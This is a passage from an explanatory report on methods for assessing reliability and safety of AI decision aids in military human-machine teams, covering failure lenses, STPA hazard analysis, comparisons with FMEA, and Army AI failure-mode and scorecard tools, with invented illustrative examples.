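|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | For inputs from a given distribution, how likely is an acceptable response? | Some recommended orders are unworkable |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable responses have a persistent pattern? | Most of the unworkable orders involve emergencies |
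| Variability | How constant is the response when the same input is repeated? | The same traffic produces two different orders |
| Stability | How much does a small change in the input change the output? | An arrival estimate moves by five seconds and the whole order changes |
| Uncertainty | How does the system handle the confidence of its inputs and report the confidence of its output? | The aid treats a rough fuel estimate as exact |
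| Robustness | Does performance degrade gracefully near or just beyond the edge of the conditions the system was designed for? | Orders become erratic when a storm diverts many flights |

Larwood and colleagues refer to "acceptable" rather than "correct" responses because some tasks have no single correct answer. Scheduling landings is probably one such task, since several sequences may be safe.

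Accuracy and bias are easy to confuse. Suppose 2% of landings are emergencies, and the aid's recommendation is acceptable in 98% of routine landings but only 50% of emergencies. Its overall accuracy is about 97%, which sounds good. To answer the bias question, the analyst looks at which landings make up the other 3%. Larwood and colleagues also recommend breaking accuracy down by type of case, and comparing the training data with data from the conditions where people will use the system.

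Language models and image generators produce random variation by design, and some systems are supposed to change their answers as they receive more data, so variability is not always a fault. But a system that receives the same report three times may mistake it for three separate pieces of evidence. The two Patriot batteries and their command centre made a similar mistake when they took one another's reports as confirmation.

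As published, both lenses deal mainly with information passing from the AI to a person. Before Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the important message went from a person to the machine. In Hawley's account, an officer ordered launchers to ready, and the automatic mode turned that order into a launch. Neither lens includes a question about whether the machine will do what a person means by a command. An analyst might still find the problem in step five by tracing the order through the software, but analysis of unsafe control actions is better suited to finding it because that method starts from commands.

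### A recommendation the controller can't understand in time

A real incident inspired the example. On 21 December 2023, a Boeing 787 from Cancun abandoned its first approach to Birmingham because of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported that the aircraft declared a fuel emergency and landed after its second approach with less than its final reserve of fuel. AeroInside's *TUI B788 at Birmingham on Dec 21st 2023, landed below minimum fuel* reports that the controller knew about the emergency but had a complex situation and a high workload, and missed an opportunity to put the 787 ahead of another aircraft. The 787 had 300 people on board, according to the BBC's *Out-of-fuel plane made to wait to land*.

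In the invented version, an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing. The controller and the aid each work out where to fit it into the sequence, and the controller then decides whether to follow the aid's recommendation. Larwood and colleagues list three specialised failures for the moment when the controller observes the recommendation:

- The recommended sequence keeps changing.
- The controller can't understand it.
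- The controller could understand it, but doing so takes too long.

If a controller can't understand the machine's recommendation in time, the recommendation provides no benefit and could do harm. Suppose the controller has 30 seconds and needs 20 to work out a plan without help. If the controller spends 15 seconds trying to understand the recommendation and then gives up, the remaining 15 are too few to work out a plan.

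Larwood and colleagues identify two possible upstream causes. One is a robustness failure, in which the aid performs worse because the traffic is at the edge of what it was designed for. For example, a storm might produce an unfamiliar mix of diverted flights, and the aid might respond with a sequence that makes no sense to the controller. The other is a stability failure, in which small changes in the data keep altering the sequence while the controller is reading it.

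The same failure can later lead to opposite behaviours. After several incomprehensible recommendations, the controller may assume that the aid is no help and ignore it without trying to understand it (disuse), or follow the recommendation anyway (misuse).

The upstream cause affects how dangerous misuse is, although Larwood and colleagues do not take the analysis this far. A controller who accepts every recommendation makes the team as error-prone as the AI. Suppose the aid is normally wrong 10% of the time, but 40% at the edge of its design conditions. If a recommendation is confusing because of a robustness failure, a controller who follows it blindly will be wrong in 40% of those cases. If it is confusing because the aid keeps switching between two almost equally good orders, following either may do little harm. An analyst who recorded only "misuse" would miss this difference.

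The example also shows a gap in the lenses, because none of the six machine questions covers whether a person can understand the output. An accurate, stable and robust aid could still display a table that takes a minute to read. Larwood and colleagues plan to add more lenses, including one for human factors. Couch and Miller's list of threats to human autonomy could be a starting point for that lens, since it includes inadequate time, lack of expertise, poor situation awareness, limited mental capacity and missing controls.

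### Remedies for causes and behaviours

For the robustness failure, Larwood and colleagues suggest warning the controller when the aid approaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, or designing it for a wider range of conditions than it should ever operate in. They acknowledge that these limits may be hard to detect and that checking whether developers have defined them correctly is an open research problem.

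For misuse and disuse, they suggest calibrating the controller's trust through training and workplace culture, making the output easier to understand, and monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. Acceptance rates alone would be hard to interpret, because a controller who starts accepting 95% of recommendations may have become complacent, or the aid may have improved. Supervisors would also need to know how many of the accepted recommendations were wrong.

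The aid's developers would have to deal with robustness and stability, while the airport would be responsible for training and monitoring. Tracing a failure in both directions is useful in practice because an analyst who stopped at "the controller ignored the aid" would probably recommend only more training.

### Evidence for the method

Larwood and colleagues say their method is not exhaustive and that analysts should adapt it to their own systems. They do not intend it to replace human factors engineering or system safety engineering. They also say the landing example does not describe a real air traffic control system.

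The paper reports no trial by independent analysts and no check of whether the predicted failures occurred in operation. The Birmingham incident is evidence that a busy controller can miss an opportunity, but not that an AI aid would fail in the way the paper describes. The published table of failures is only an extract and gives failure modes for just one interaction. It includes a message from the controller to the aid but leaves its failure mode blank.

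The method doesn't estimate likelihood or severity either, so it can't show which failures matter most or whether a system is ready for fielding. It is more useful for writing requirements and planning tests. At an early stage nobody can say how stable the landing aid will be, but the analysis could lead to a requirement that the order stay fixed for 20 seconds unless there is an emergency. A tester could later check whether the aid meets that requirement.

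### What a validation study would look like

A validation study would compare the failures the method predicts with the failures that occur when people use the system. Several teams of analysts, none from Synoptix, would receive the same description of a new decision aid and the same number of hours to analyze it. Half would use paired loops and half would use a familiar method such as FMEA. All the teams would submit their lists of predicted failures before testing began. Military operators would then use the aid in a simulator while observers who had not seen the lists recorded what went wrong.

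Suppose the observers record 20 kinds of failure. One team using paired loops listed 40 kinds, including 15 of those 20, and one team using FMEA listed 25, including 12 of the 20. The paired-loop team predicted more of the failures that occurred (75% compared with 60%), but it also listed more that nobody saw (25 compared with 13). A difference of three correct predictions could easily come from who was on each team, so the study would need several teams for each method.

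A predicted failure may be real even if it doesn't occur in the simulator. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one landing in 20, the researchers would need 59 independent runs. For a failure that occurs in one landing in 1,000, they would need about 3,000.

The study should also test the causal claims. Researchers could compare four versions of the task, combining a steady or changing recommendation with traffic inside or at the edge of the aid's design conditions. For each version, they would measure how long operators took to understand the recommendation, how many wrong recommendations they accepted and how many right ones they rejected. If operators understood changing recommendations as quickly as steady ones, that would cast doubt on the claim that unstable recommendations cause confusion. Testing whether repeated confusion leads to disuse would take several sessions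 with the same operators.

Goodman's Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, *Understanding Effects of Autonomous Agent Timing on Human-Agent Teams*, combined modelling and simulation with human-in-the-loop experiments. The Institute for Defense Analyses' framework for choosing measures of human-machine teams pairs measures of the person with measures of the machine, so researchers who assessed an operator's attention and judgement would also assess how the software processed information and reached its decision.

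Researchers would eventually have to compare the analysts' lists with logs from the aid's first years in service. A simulator includes only the conditions its designers thought of, and they may have overlooked the same things as the analysts.

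## Analysing unsafe control actions in Army mission software

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards by examining commands, such as the order that may have made a Patriot launcher fire when an officer only meant to ready it. Analysts can begin without a list of failure modes. They decide which losses to prevent, identify who or what can give each command, and ask when the command, or its absence, could lead to one of those losses.

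Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the method. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as anything stakeholders find unacceptable, which can include a failed mission as well as a death or a wrecked aircraft. An assessor can therefore use STPA for reliability as well as safety, although it doesn't estimate a probability. The handbook defines a hazard more narrowly than MIL-STD-882E does, as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. An aircraft flying too close to a mountain is one example. The handbook treats a failed brake or a distracted operator as a possible cause of a hazard.

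### Why an Army safety office added STPA

The safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command (AMCOM) works on the safety certification that aviation systems need before the Army releases them to soldiers. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a May 2024 webinar for the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center, a Pentagon information service, describes the office's approach to AI. Mutuel, who works in the office, warned that current safety requirements probably don't suit AI. The office expects to handle systems ranging from software that supports human decisions to software that makes decisions a person can override.

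Specialists in hardware, software, cybersecurity and human factors have traditionally worked separately. The causes of the Tornado's loss in 2003 spanned several of these fields. STPA gives the specialists one model to examine together. Mutuel recommended it for hazards that don't result from failures, for human contributions that come from doctrine or training, and for the unintended effects of connecting systems.

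The main example was "launched effects", drones and similar devices that an aircraft releases in flight. The analysis covered the command post, remote operators, friendly forces and noncombatants as well as the aircraft. Mutuel reported that the analysis revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases for several disciplines, but gave no counts and no comparison with another method. It is therefore unclear whether a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) would have found the same gaps.

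### The four steps

1. Define the losses. AMCOM lists the stakeholders and asks what each of them values. For launched effects, the list ran from commanders and aircrews to maintainers, noncombatants and pilot instructors. The analysts then name the hazards that could lead to each loss.
2. Model who controls what. The analysts draw a control structure, a diagram in which commands go down from each controller and feedback comes back up. A controller can be a person or a piece of software.
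3. Identify the unsafe control actions. These are commands, or missing commands, that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Find the loss scenarios. The analysts ask why a controller might act unsafely, and why a safe command might not have the intended effect.

In the third step, the analysts check each command against four standard ways in which it can be unsafe:

- The controller doesn't give the command, and its absence leads to a hazard.
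- The controller gives the command, and this leads to a hazard.
- The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- A continuous command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete, but an analysis that uses them can still be incomplete because the analysts have to think of the contexts themselves. For example, braking is safe after landing but dangerous during take-off, and a table won't include take-off unless someone thinks of it.

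*A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft* (Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues, 2016) gives more detail than the webinar. The team analysed two parts of the warning system on the Army's UH-60MU Black Hawk helicopter and found 126 unsafe control actions, 68 of them at the interface between the crew and the cockpit controls and displays. In one, a crew with only battery power left doesn't turn off enough equipment to allow time for a safe landing. The crew might not realise that it has only battery power because other warnings mask the relevant one, or it might know but be unable to tell quickly which equipment it can do without. Either scenario can happen without a fault in the warning system. The manuals told crews to disconnect unnecessary equipment, but not which items to turn off or how much power each used.

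### An illustrative route approval

The following example is illustrative, and its figures are invented. A helicopter carrying troops has an AI aid that recommends routes around enemy missile launchers. The pilot approves or rejects each route, and the flight computer flies the approved one. Every component meets its specification:

- The threat picture updates every 60 seconds.
- The aid calculates a route within 20 seconds.
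- The pilot answers within 90 seconds.
- The flight computer starts following a route as soon as the pilot approves it.

The launchers are mobile, so a route is unsafe if its threat data is more than 120 seconds old.

**Losses and hazards.** The losses are the death of anyone aboard, the loss of the helicopter and a failure to deliver the troops. The analysts name two hazards that could lead to these losses: flying within range of a launcher and flying too close to the ground.

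In the control structure, the pilot controls the flight computer, which controls the helicopter. The aid's recommendation counts as feedback to the pilot, who has authority over the route. The screen shows the route and the launchers but not the age of the threat data.

**Unsafe control actions.** The table applies the four ways to the pilot's approval.

| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
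|---|---|---|
| Not given | Pilot doesn't approve a new route when the current one leads towards a launcher | Within missile range |
| Given | Pilot approves a route when a launcher has moved close to it since the last update | Within missile range |
| Given too late | Pilot approves a route after the helicopter has passed its first turn | Too close to the ground |
| Stops too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable, because approval is instantaneous | None |

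The fourth way would apply to the flight computer's steering, for instance if the computer stopped following the route while the helicopter was still within range.

In the loss scenario for the outdated approval, a launcher moves just after an update. The aid starts with a picture almost 60 seconds old and takes 20 seconds, and the pilot takes another 90 to approve. By then the data is nearly 170 seconds old, but the pilot believes it is current because the screen doesn't show that it is old.

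In the late-approval case, the first turn is 4 km ahead when the recommendation appears. At 120 knots the helicopter reaches it in about 65 seconds. The pilot is busy with a radio call and approves the route after 80 seconds, within the 90 allowed. By then the helicopter is more than 900 metres past the turn, and the flight computer cuts across to rejoin the route over a ridge that nobody has checked.

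A safe approval can also have the wrong effect. The pilot might approve a good route just as the aid replaces it with a newer one, and the flight computer might then load a route the pilot has never seen.

The developers could require the aid to withdraw a route once its threat data is 120 seconds old. In the worst case this would leave the pilot only 40 seconds, and a pilot who needed longer would have no new route to approve, which leads back to the first row of the table. Updating the threat picture every ten seconds would keep the total to 120 seconds and still give the pilot 90. Faster updates wouldn't prevent the late approval, so the screen would also have to show a deadline based on the distance to the first turn. Testers could check both remedies in a simulator by moving a launcher between an update and an approval, and by distracting the pilot as the turn approached.

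### Accidents in which no component fails

An analyst who checked each component of the route system against its specification would find nothing wrong. This is the main argument for using STPA rather than a catalogue of failure modes. Leveson and Thomas argue that methods such as FMEA divide a system into parts, study each part and combine the results, which works only if the parts behave the same way alone as together. They also object to calculating failure probabilities for software and people, because neither fails at random.

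Real cases support the argument. In one, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the way, so the software substituted a live missile that was in a better position. The pilot had followed instructions and the software had done what its designers intended, but apparently nobody involved knew it could make the substitution.

Another case is the crash of a Lufthansa A320 at Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft's software checked for weight on both main landing-gear legs and for spinning wheels before it allowed full braking. A crosswind made the aircraft touch down on one side first, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. According to Thomas (2018), the thrust reversers didn't deploy for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. The software had worked as designed, and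 Airbus later lowered the weight threshold from 6.3 tons to 2 tons.

### What a catalogue can still do

How far this argument applies depends on what counts as a failure. A catalogue limited to components that break their specifications will omit the late approval. But an exchange between a person and a machine can also fail to do what is needed, and a catalogue that counts such failures would include "pilot approves a route based on outdated data" as an ordinary entry. The Navy list already includes, as a root cause, events that move too fast for the human-machine decision process. STPA is most useful for finding such an entry the first time. Other programmes can then check for it without repeating the analysis.

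A catalogue is also quicker to apply. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items STPA analysts must produce and maintain can grow exponentially, and proposes using language models to help write the unsafe control actions and scenarios. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, set out a more formal way to write scenarios, partly because beginners get stuck at that step. Mutuel stressed that the results depend on the team, whose key members need training and experience. An office reviewing ten programmes may have enough people to apply a shared checklist to each one, but not to run a full analysis of each.

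Comparing programmes is harder with STPA than with a common catalogue, which at least lets an assessor ask the same questions about each aircraft. The number of unsafe control actions depends partly on how finely the analysts divided the commands, so the Black Hawk's 126 don't make it twice as dangerous as an aircraft with 63.

STPA also doesn't show how often a scenario will occur. In the route example, suppose the aid always takes 20 seconds and starts at a random point in the update cycle. A third of approvals would use data more than 120 seconds old if pilots always took 60 seconds to answer, but none would if they always took 40 seconds or less. An assessor would have to measure the pilots' response times to know which figure was closer to the actual rate.

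*A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis on the Pentagon's risk matrix, proposes replacing probability with the effectiveness of mitigations. This avoids guessing a frequency, but a good safeguard against a common hazard may still allow more accidents than a poor safeguard against a rare one. AMCOM fits STPA into the existing MIL-STD-882E process. Mutuel concluded that such analyses were not a complete solution.

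### Comparisons with FMEA

Leveson and Thomas, who advocate STPA, claim that in comparisons so far it has found every scenario that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. Its advantage was smaller in two independent comparisons.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) had 21 students in three groups look for software safety requirements in three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used FMEA, STPA and a third method, with a different system for each method.

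| Measure | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found in the car system | 21 | 22 |
| Hazards that only this method found | 8 | 9 |
| Students' average share of all reported requirements | 33% | 44% |
| Students' average share of requirement types | 60% | 70% |
| Students' average time | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

In the car system, STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. They had 13 in common, so together they found 30. Either method alone would have missed more than a quarter of these, which contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do. There may also be hazards that neither found. FMEA found 59% of STPA's hazards, and if it found the same share of all hazards, the total would be about 36. The true number could be higher, since both methods probably find the obvious hazards.

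The car study also supports the claim that failure-mode methods can cover interactions. The two FMEA entries with the highest priority numbers were failed handovers between automatic and manual braking. However, the analysts attributed both to software defects, so these entries don't cover a driver who misunderstands which mode the brakes are in.

In the student experiment, STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA in 23% more time. This doesn't support the claim of much lower cost, but the students were beginners, and an experienced team might be faster. Each session was limited to two hours, so the STPA groups may have run out of time. The researchers measured each method against everything the groups reported, so the results don't show how many important requirements every group missed.

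Abrecht and colleagues compared their Black Hawk results with an independent safety analysis of the same aircraft. They reported that STPA found the same causes of hazards, plus design flaws and human behaviour that the earlier analysis had missed. Leveson co-wrote the paper. The earlier analysis used a broader safety process, so this wasn't a direct test against FMEA. None of the three comparisons involved a military crew working with an AI aid.

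### Applying STPA to AI in 2025 and 2026

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA, which is based on the STAMP theory of accidents, to the problem of keeping AI systems under human control. It points out that people can be part of the controller, the controlled process, the sensing or the actuation. This flexibility would suit human-AI teams, whose members may change roles. The pilot in the route example controls the machine, but if software assigned targets to a drone crew, the software would be the controller and the crew would be part of the process it controls. The paper's test used a very simple control system.

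*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). One of its safety constraints requires oversight always to match the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. For the helicopter, this would mean reviewing the pilot's checks whenever an update gave the aid more authority. SEI (2026), a software research institute at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced STPA for AI systems in an April webcast.

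Analysts can also build on the Black Hawk study when they assess a human-AI team. In that study, human controllers need a mental model of both the aircraft and the automation. A pilot whose mental model predates an update to the route aid may approve a bad route, even if the threat data is current and the pilot approves it on time.

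## The US Army's AI failure mode wheel and reliability scorecard

The DEVCOM Analysis Center, which provides reliability expertise within the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command, has built two tools that can serve as shared checklists for AI programmes. An interactive "failure mode wheel" lists 31 ways an AI system could fail. Assessors use the other tool, a scorecard, to rate a developer's completed and planned engineering work to prevent failures.

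DEVCOM Analysis Center's *Adapting U.S. Army Acquisition to Ensure the Reliability and Safety* (2023) warned that autonomous vehicles would combine human, machine and autonomous controllers in complex ways, and that limited testing would make the problem worse. The Center therefore looks at engineering work before test results exist, using a scorecard that assessors can fill in while the system is still only a plan.

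### What the Army has published

Bond (2025), in *DEVCOM Analysis Center*, gives the Army's own account of both tools. Programme managers, developers and users can consult the wheel early in a programme to find and reduce risks. The Army calls it a "living" tool, so its list of failure modes may change. An assessor who cites it should therefore record the date.

The article includes a picture of the wheel, but its text doesn't list the 31 modes or give the number that concern teaming. It comes closest to defining a teaming failure in a list of concerns about robots and autonomous ground vehicles. The list includes "teaming breakdowns", in which ineffective interactions between people and machines may degrade the AI's performance and the user's situational awareness.

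An assessor couldn't sort incidents with that sentence alone. It covers an operator who accepts a wrong label, one who mutes a correct alarm, and one who has lost track of the system's mode, and each needs a different fix. It also describes what a breakdown may lead to, but not what the person or the machine does. The wheel itself may define its teaming modes more precisely.

The published concerns also overlap. If someone paints a false road marking that sends a vehicle the wrong way, and its operator can see the real road but doesn't intervene, the incident is a navigation exploit, an adversarial attack and a teaming breakdown.

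The wheel is free to use in the Center's online reliability dashboard, but users need a Defense Department access card and a connection to a government network. Others can request the older versions of the Center's models and tools, subject to its approval. Federal News Network's *On DoD* (2025) advertised a public webcast in September 2025 in which Nathan Herbert, one of the Center's reliability analysts, was due to discuss AI failures and the Center's tools.

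Less is public about the AI scorecard. Bond reports that the Center adapted it from traditional reliability assessments and that it covers factors such as model selection, data quality and configuration management (tracking which versions of software and data are in use). Bond doesn't give the scorecard's elements, rating definitions or weights, or say whether it is on the dashboard. The Center's earlier scorecards are much better documented, so they are the best guide to how the AI scorecard might work.

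The Naval Postgraduate School's list of root causes also has 31 entries, but it is a different list, and the matching number seems to be a coincidence.

### The earlier scorecards

Shepler (2010), in *New Army and DoD Reliability Scorecard*, traces the general scorecard's background to a reliability policy that the Army's acquisition chief released in December 2007. The Analysis Center, then called the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, developed the scorecard with the Army Evaluation Center.

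*New Army and DoD reliability scorecard* (Shepler and Welliver, 2010) describes a spreadsheet for rating a supplier's reliability practices. At the start of a programme, assessors may have only the supplier's plan to base their ratings on. The ratings should become more accurate as assessors add information from technical meetings, early reliability tests and the "reliability case", a document in which the supplier explains how it will meet the requirements and reports its progress.

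A separate software scorecard followed because software was causing many of the failures in Army tests. *Scorecard Reviews for Improved Software Reliability* (Pohland and Bernreuther, 2014) cites a sample of hardware-software systems in which software accounted for 52% of all failures, and 82% in the worst case. By April 2024 the Center had replaced both scorecards with a shorter one (Goldman, 2024, *U.S. Army Combat Capabilities Development Command (DEVCOM) Analysis Center (DAC) RelTools Dashboard*).

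| Scorecard | Elements | Categories | Possible ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (2010) | 40 | 8 | High, medium or low risk; not evaluated | Weighted risk scores for the programme and each category |
| Software (2014) | 57 | 7 | High, medium or low risk; not evaluated | Weighted risk score from 1 to 100; summary of each category |
| Replacement for both (2024) | 32 | 8 | Not achieved; partially achieved or needs improvement; fully achieved; not applicable | Summary of the ratings |

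The software scorecard has 57 elements in seven categories: programme management (12), requirements (nine), design capabilities (seven), system design (seven), design for reliability (five), customer testing (nine), and fielding and sustainment (eight). Three elements directly concern the person using the software: usability of the design, usability and suitability in testing, and training. At least two more relate to the user less directly. "Supporting disciplines" includes human factors, and "use cases" help the customer and developer agree on what the software has to do.

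Pohland and Bernreuther treat usability as part of reliability because a user's misunderstanding can endanger soldiers in combat. This is a good basis for rating teaming. But elements for later stages carry less weight in the scorecard than those for earlier ones. Training belongs to the last category, fielding and sustainment, so it counts for less in the total.

### How ratings become a score

The software scorecard sets criteria for rating each element red (high risk), yellow (medium risk) or green (low risk). For example, a developer earns green for developmental testing if unit tests cover every software module, integration tests include every module and every external system or a stand-in for it, and the test data represents operational use at full scale.

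Pohland and Bernreuther recommend that specialists from several fields rate the project separately and then discuss their differences until they agree. The raters also record their reasons and recommendations. Pohland and Bernreuther write that the discussions are usually as valuable as the scores.

The spreadsheet then combines the ratings. A weighted average would be the simplest way to do this:

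risk score = sum of (weight × rating value) ÷ sum of weights.

The article doesn't give the rating values or the weights, but one of its examples is consistent with this formula. A category with one high, two medium and two low ratings has a risk score of 40. If high counts as 100, medium as 50 and low as 0, and the weights are equal, the average is (100 + 50 + 50 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 40.

These values imply that two medium risks are as bad as one high risk. Nobody has measured whether that is true, so the score shares a weakness of ordinal risk matrices.

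If an element doesn't apply to a project, the raters can mark it "not evaluated". The spreadsheet leaves it out and calculates the score from the remaining elements.

### An illustrative example

The elements, weights and ratings in the following example are invented, and the Army's AI scorecard may work differently. Two programmes are each developing software to label vehicles in drone video. Each programme's scorecard has 15 technical elements with a weight of 2 and three teaming elements with a weight of 1, following the software scorecard, which gave training a lower weight.

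Programme A has a strong model, but its operator training is weak. Its 15 technical ratings are all low risk except for two mediums. Its three teaming ratings are as follows:

- The display is medium risk, because it shows the label but hides the model's confidence behind a menu.
- Operator training is high risk, because the course uses only examples that the software labelled correctly.
- Trials with operators are high risk, because the developer hasn't planned any.

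Programme B has no high-risk ratings. It has one medium in each of the five categories, and everything else is low.

| Category | Elements | Weight of each | Programme A's risk score | Programme B's risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model selection and training | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Data quality | 4 | 2 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Configuration management | 3 | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| Testing of the model | 4 | 2 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
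| Teaming | 3 | 1 | 83 | 17 |
| Overall | 18 | | 14 | 14 |

Both programmes score 14 out of 100, which looks like low risk. A manager who saw only this score would have no reason to treat them differently, even though Programme A is about to give its software to people who have never seen it make a mistake.

Changing the weights doesn't help much. With equal weights, Programme A's overall score would still be only 19. Each teaming element would need 6.5 times the weight of a technical element to bring the overall score up to 50, and the scorecard would then be poor at detecting technical problems.

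The "not evaluated" option makes the problem worse. Suppose Programme A's raters use it for training and trials because neither has begun. The programme's overall score improves from 14 to 8 and its teaming score from 83 to 50. The overall score would also be 8 if the developer did the work and earned low-risk ratings for both. Readers therefore can't tell from the overall score whether a programme has closed its gaps or left them out. Pohland and Bernreuther intended the option for elements that don't apply, and they encourage raters to assess fielding activities early, even when the work isn't due yet. Their spreadsheet also counts the elements left out of each category, so a careful reader could notice the omission.

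A small change in the score can accompany a large change in the team's error rate. Suppose the model mislabels 5% of vehicles. Badly trained analysts accept 90% of its wrong labels and reject 5% of its right ones, while well-trained analysts accept 30% and reject 1%. The earlier formula would give a team error rate of 9.25% with bad training and 2.45% with good training. Closing the two gaps would remove almost three-quarters of the team's errors but change the overall score by only six points.

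An average is still useful for sorting many projects, which Pohland and Bernreuther call "triaging". If one programme scores 14 and another 70, a small reliability office knows where to send people first. Anyone who read past the overall score would also see Programme A's two high-risk ratings in the category summaries. Goldman's description of the 2024 scorecard mentions neither weights nor an overall score. If the Center has dropped the overall score, managers will have to read the individual ratings.

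### Averages and gates

In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) propose a minimum for each area, which avoids the averaging problem. They start from technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from level 1 (researchers have observed the basic principles) to level 9 (the system has worked successfully in operation). They argue that a prototype can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data, and that the scale doesn't explicitly cover data quality, transparency or users' trust.

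They would add five criteria, each of which acts as a gate:

- Alignment is the match between the AI's behaviour and the commander's goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement.
- Justified confidence is evidence from testing that the system performs reliably, including with people involved.
- Governance covers oversight, accountability, control of model versions and monitoring after fielding.
- Data readiness is the quality, quantity and relevance of the data.
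- Human readiness covers training, procedures, the interface and how well users' trust matches the system's abilities.

Under this scheme Programme A would probably fail on human readiness, and its good data and configuration management couldn't make up for that. Human readiness also covers commanders, who could cause as much trouble as operators if they misunderstood an AI's reports.

In practice the gates might be less strict than they sound. Browne and Bailey would let an urgently needed system deploy with one criterion only partly met if the shortfall was known and someone had planned how to manage it. Their examples of low scores that should stop a deployment are for alignment and confidence, not human readiness. They recommend at least minimal human readiness before first use, such as trained key personnel and an initial set of procedures. Programme A might meet this minimum by putting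 its key analysts through its existing course, even though that course is inadequate.

The value of a human readiness gate therefore depends on the evidence required to pass it. Browne and Bailey suggest training completion rates, performance in exercises, and simulator tests that require operators to respond correctly. Completion rates only show that people attended. A simulator test that included wrong labels could show whether the course had worked, but would need a finished system or a realistic simulator. For this reason, Browne and Bailey expect human readiness to lag behind the other criteria.

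Averages suit a reliability office deciding which programme to help first, while gates suit a release authority deciding whether a particular system should go to soldiers.

### From a failure mode to a release decision

CSIAC, the Pentagon information centre, has explained how a catalogue of failure modes can lead to a scorecard. Its webinar, listed in *Webinars* as "AI Reliability Risk Assessment", starts with the less familiar ways AI fails and the engineering practices that could prevent them. CSIAC breaks these practices into detailed elements, and an evaluator compares the developer's work against them. Developers and system integrators can use the same elements to check their own work.

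For Programme A, the reasoning might run like this:

1. The catalogue contains the failure mode "operator accepts a wrong label after many right ones".
2. Three practices could reduce it: a course that includes wrong labels, a display that shows the model's confidence, and a trial in which observers count the wrong labels that operators accept.
3. The evaluator finds that the course has no wrong labels, the display hides the confidence figure and nobody has planned a trial.
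4. The evaluator flags all three gaps as risks and recommends what to do about them.

A flag can lead to a design change or more testing. Programme A's developer could move the confidence figure next to the label within weeks, but a trial would need analysts, realistic video and a date in the test schedule. Pohland and Bernreuther expect the team to investigate each weak area and choose suitable practices, as their scorecard doesn't prescribe a remedy.

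This chain can't flag a failure mode that is missing from the catalogue. In the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, two Patriot batteries and a command centre reinforced one another's mistake. Unless the wheel includes that kind of failure, the scorecard may have no element for assessing whether crews can tell an independent report from a repeated one.

The flags could also inform materiel release, the process by which the Army certifies that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable before issuing it to units. Army Regulation 770-3 governs the process. Werner (2023), in *Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI*, lists the questions that reviewers ask and the documents that contain the answers. Some of these questions and documents concern teaming, and they appear under safety, suitability and supportability alike.

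| Requirement | Questions that bear on teaming | Relevant documents |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Has the programme identified hazards to soldiers and civilians, and reduced or accepted them? | System Safety Risk Assessment |
| Suitable | How will the system work in an operational setting? Is it reliable enough for its missions? | Evaluation by the Army's test command; Quality and Reliability Statement; Human Systems Integration Assessment |
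| Supportable | Has the programme developed training and had it approved? | Training Assessment |

The scorecard isn't on Werner's list of documents, so a flag could influence the decision only indirectly, for example through the reliability statement or the test command's evaluation.

Splitting the evidence in this way could also cause reviewers to miss a teaming failure. They might accept Programme A's system as supportable because the programme has a training course, and the reliability statement might be favourable because the model is accurate. Reviewers would find the problem only if they asked whether the course prepares analysts for the model's mistakes. That question fits naturally in the Human Systems Integration Assessment, since Werner says the assessment should establish where the system is capable or limited and include measures of how people interact with it.

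Werner, an engineer at the Army's Armaments Center, lists users' unknown trust in AI among the challenges of the technology. He and his colleagues used a failure mode analysis to draw up a roadmap of more than 100 activities needed to reduce the risk of releasing AI systems. *Summary of DEVCOM AC Work on Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Schumeg and Werner, 2023) includes a question for evaluators about whether soldiers use the AI as intended. Evaluators can answer it only by running a trial with operators. These accounts predate the 2026 policy that gave release decisions to portfolio acquisition executives, so the documents reviewers require may have changed since.

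### Rating practices and measuring reliability

A low risk score means the developer has followed good practices, or plans to. It doesn't give the probability that the system will complete its mission. Two developers could follow the same practices and build systems that fail at very different rates if one has a harder problem to solve.

Averaging the reliability of a mission's parts can also overstate its chance of success. Suppose a mission needs five independent things to go right. Four of them go right 99% of the time, and the fifth, the operator's decision, is right 60% of the time. The average is 91%, but the chance that all five go right is only about 58%. A scorecard that averages its categories lets the model's strengths offset the operator's weakness, which they can't do in this mission.

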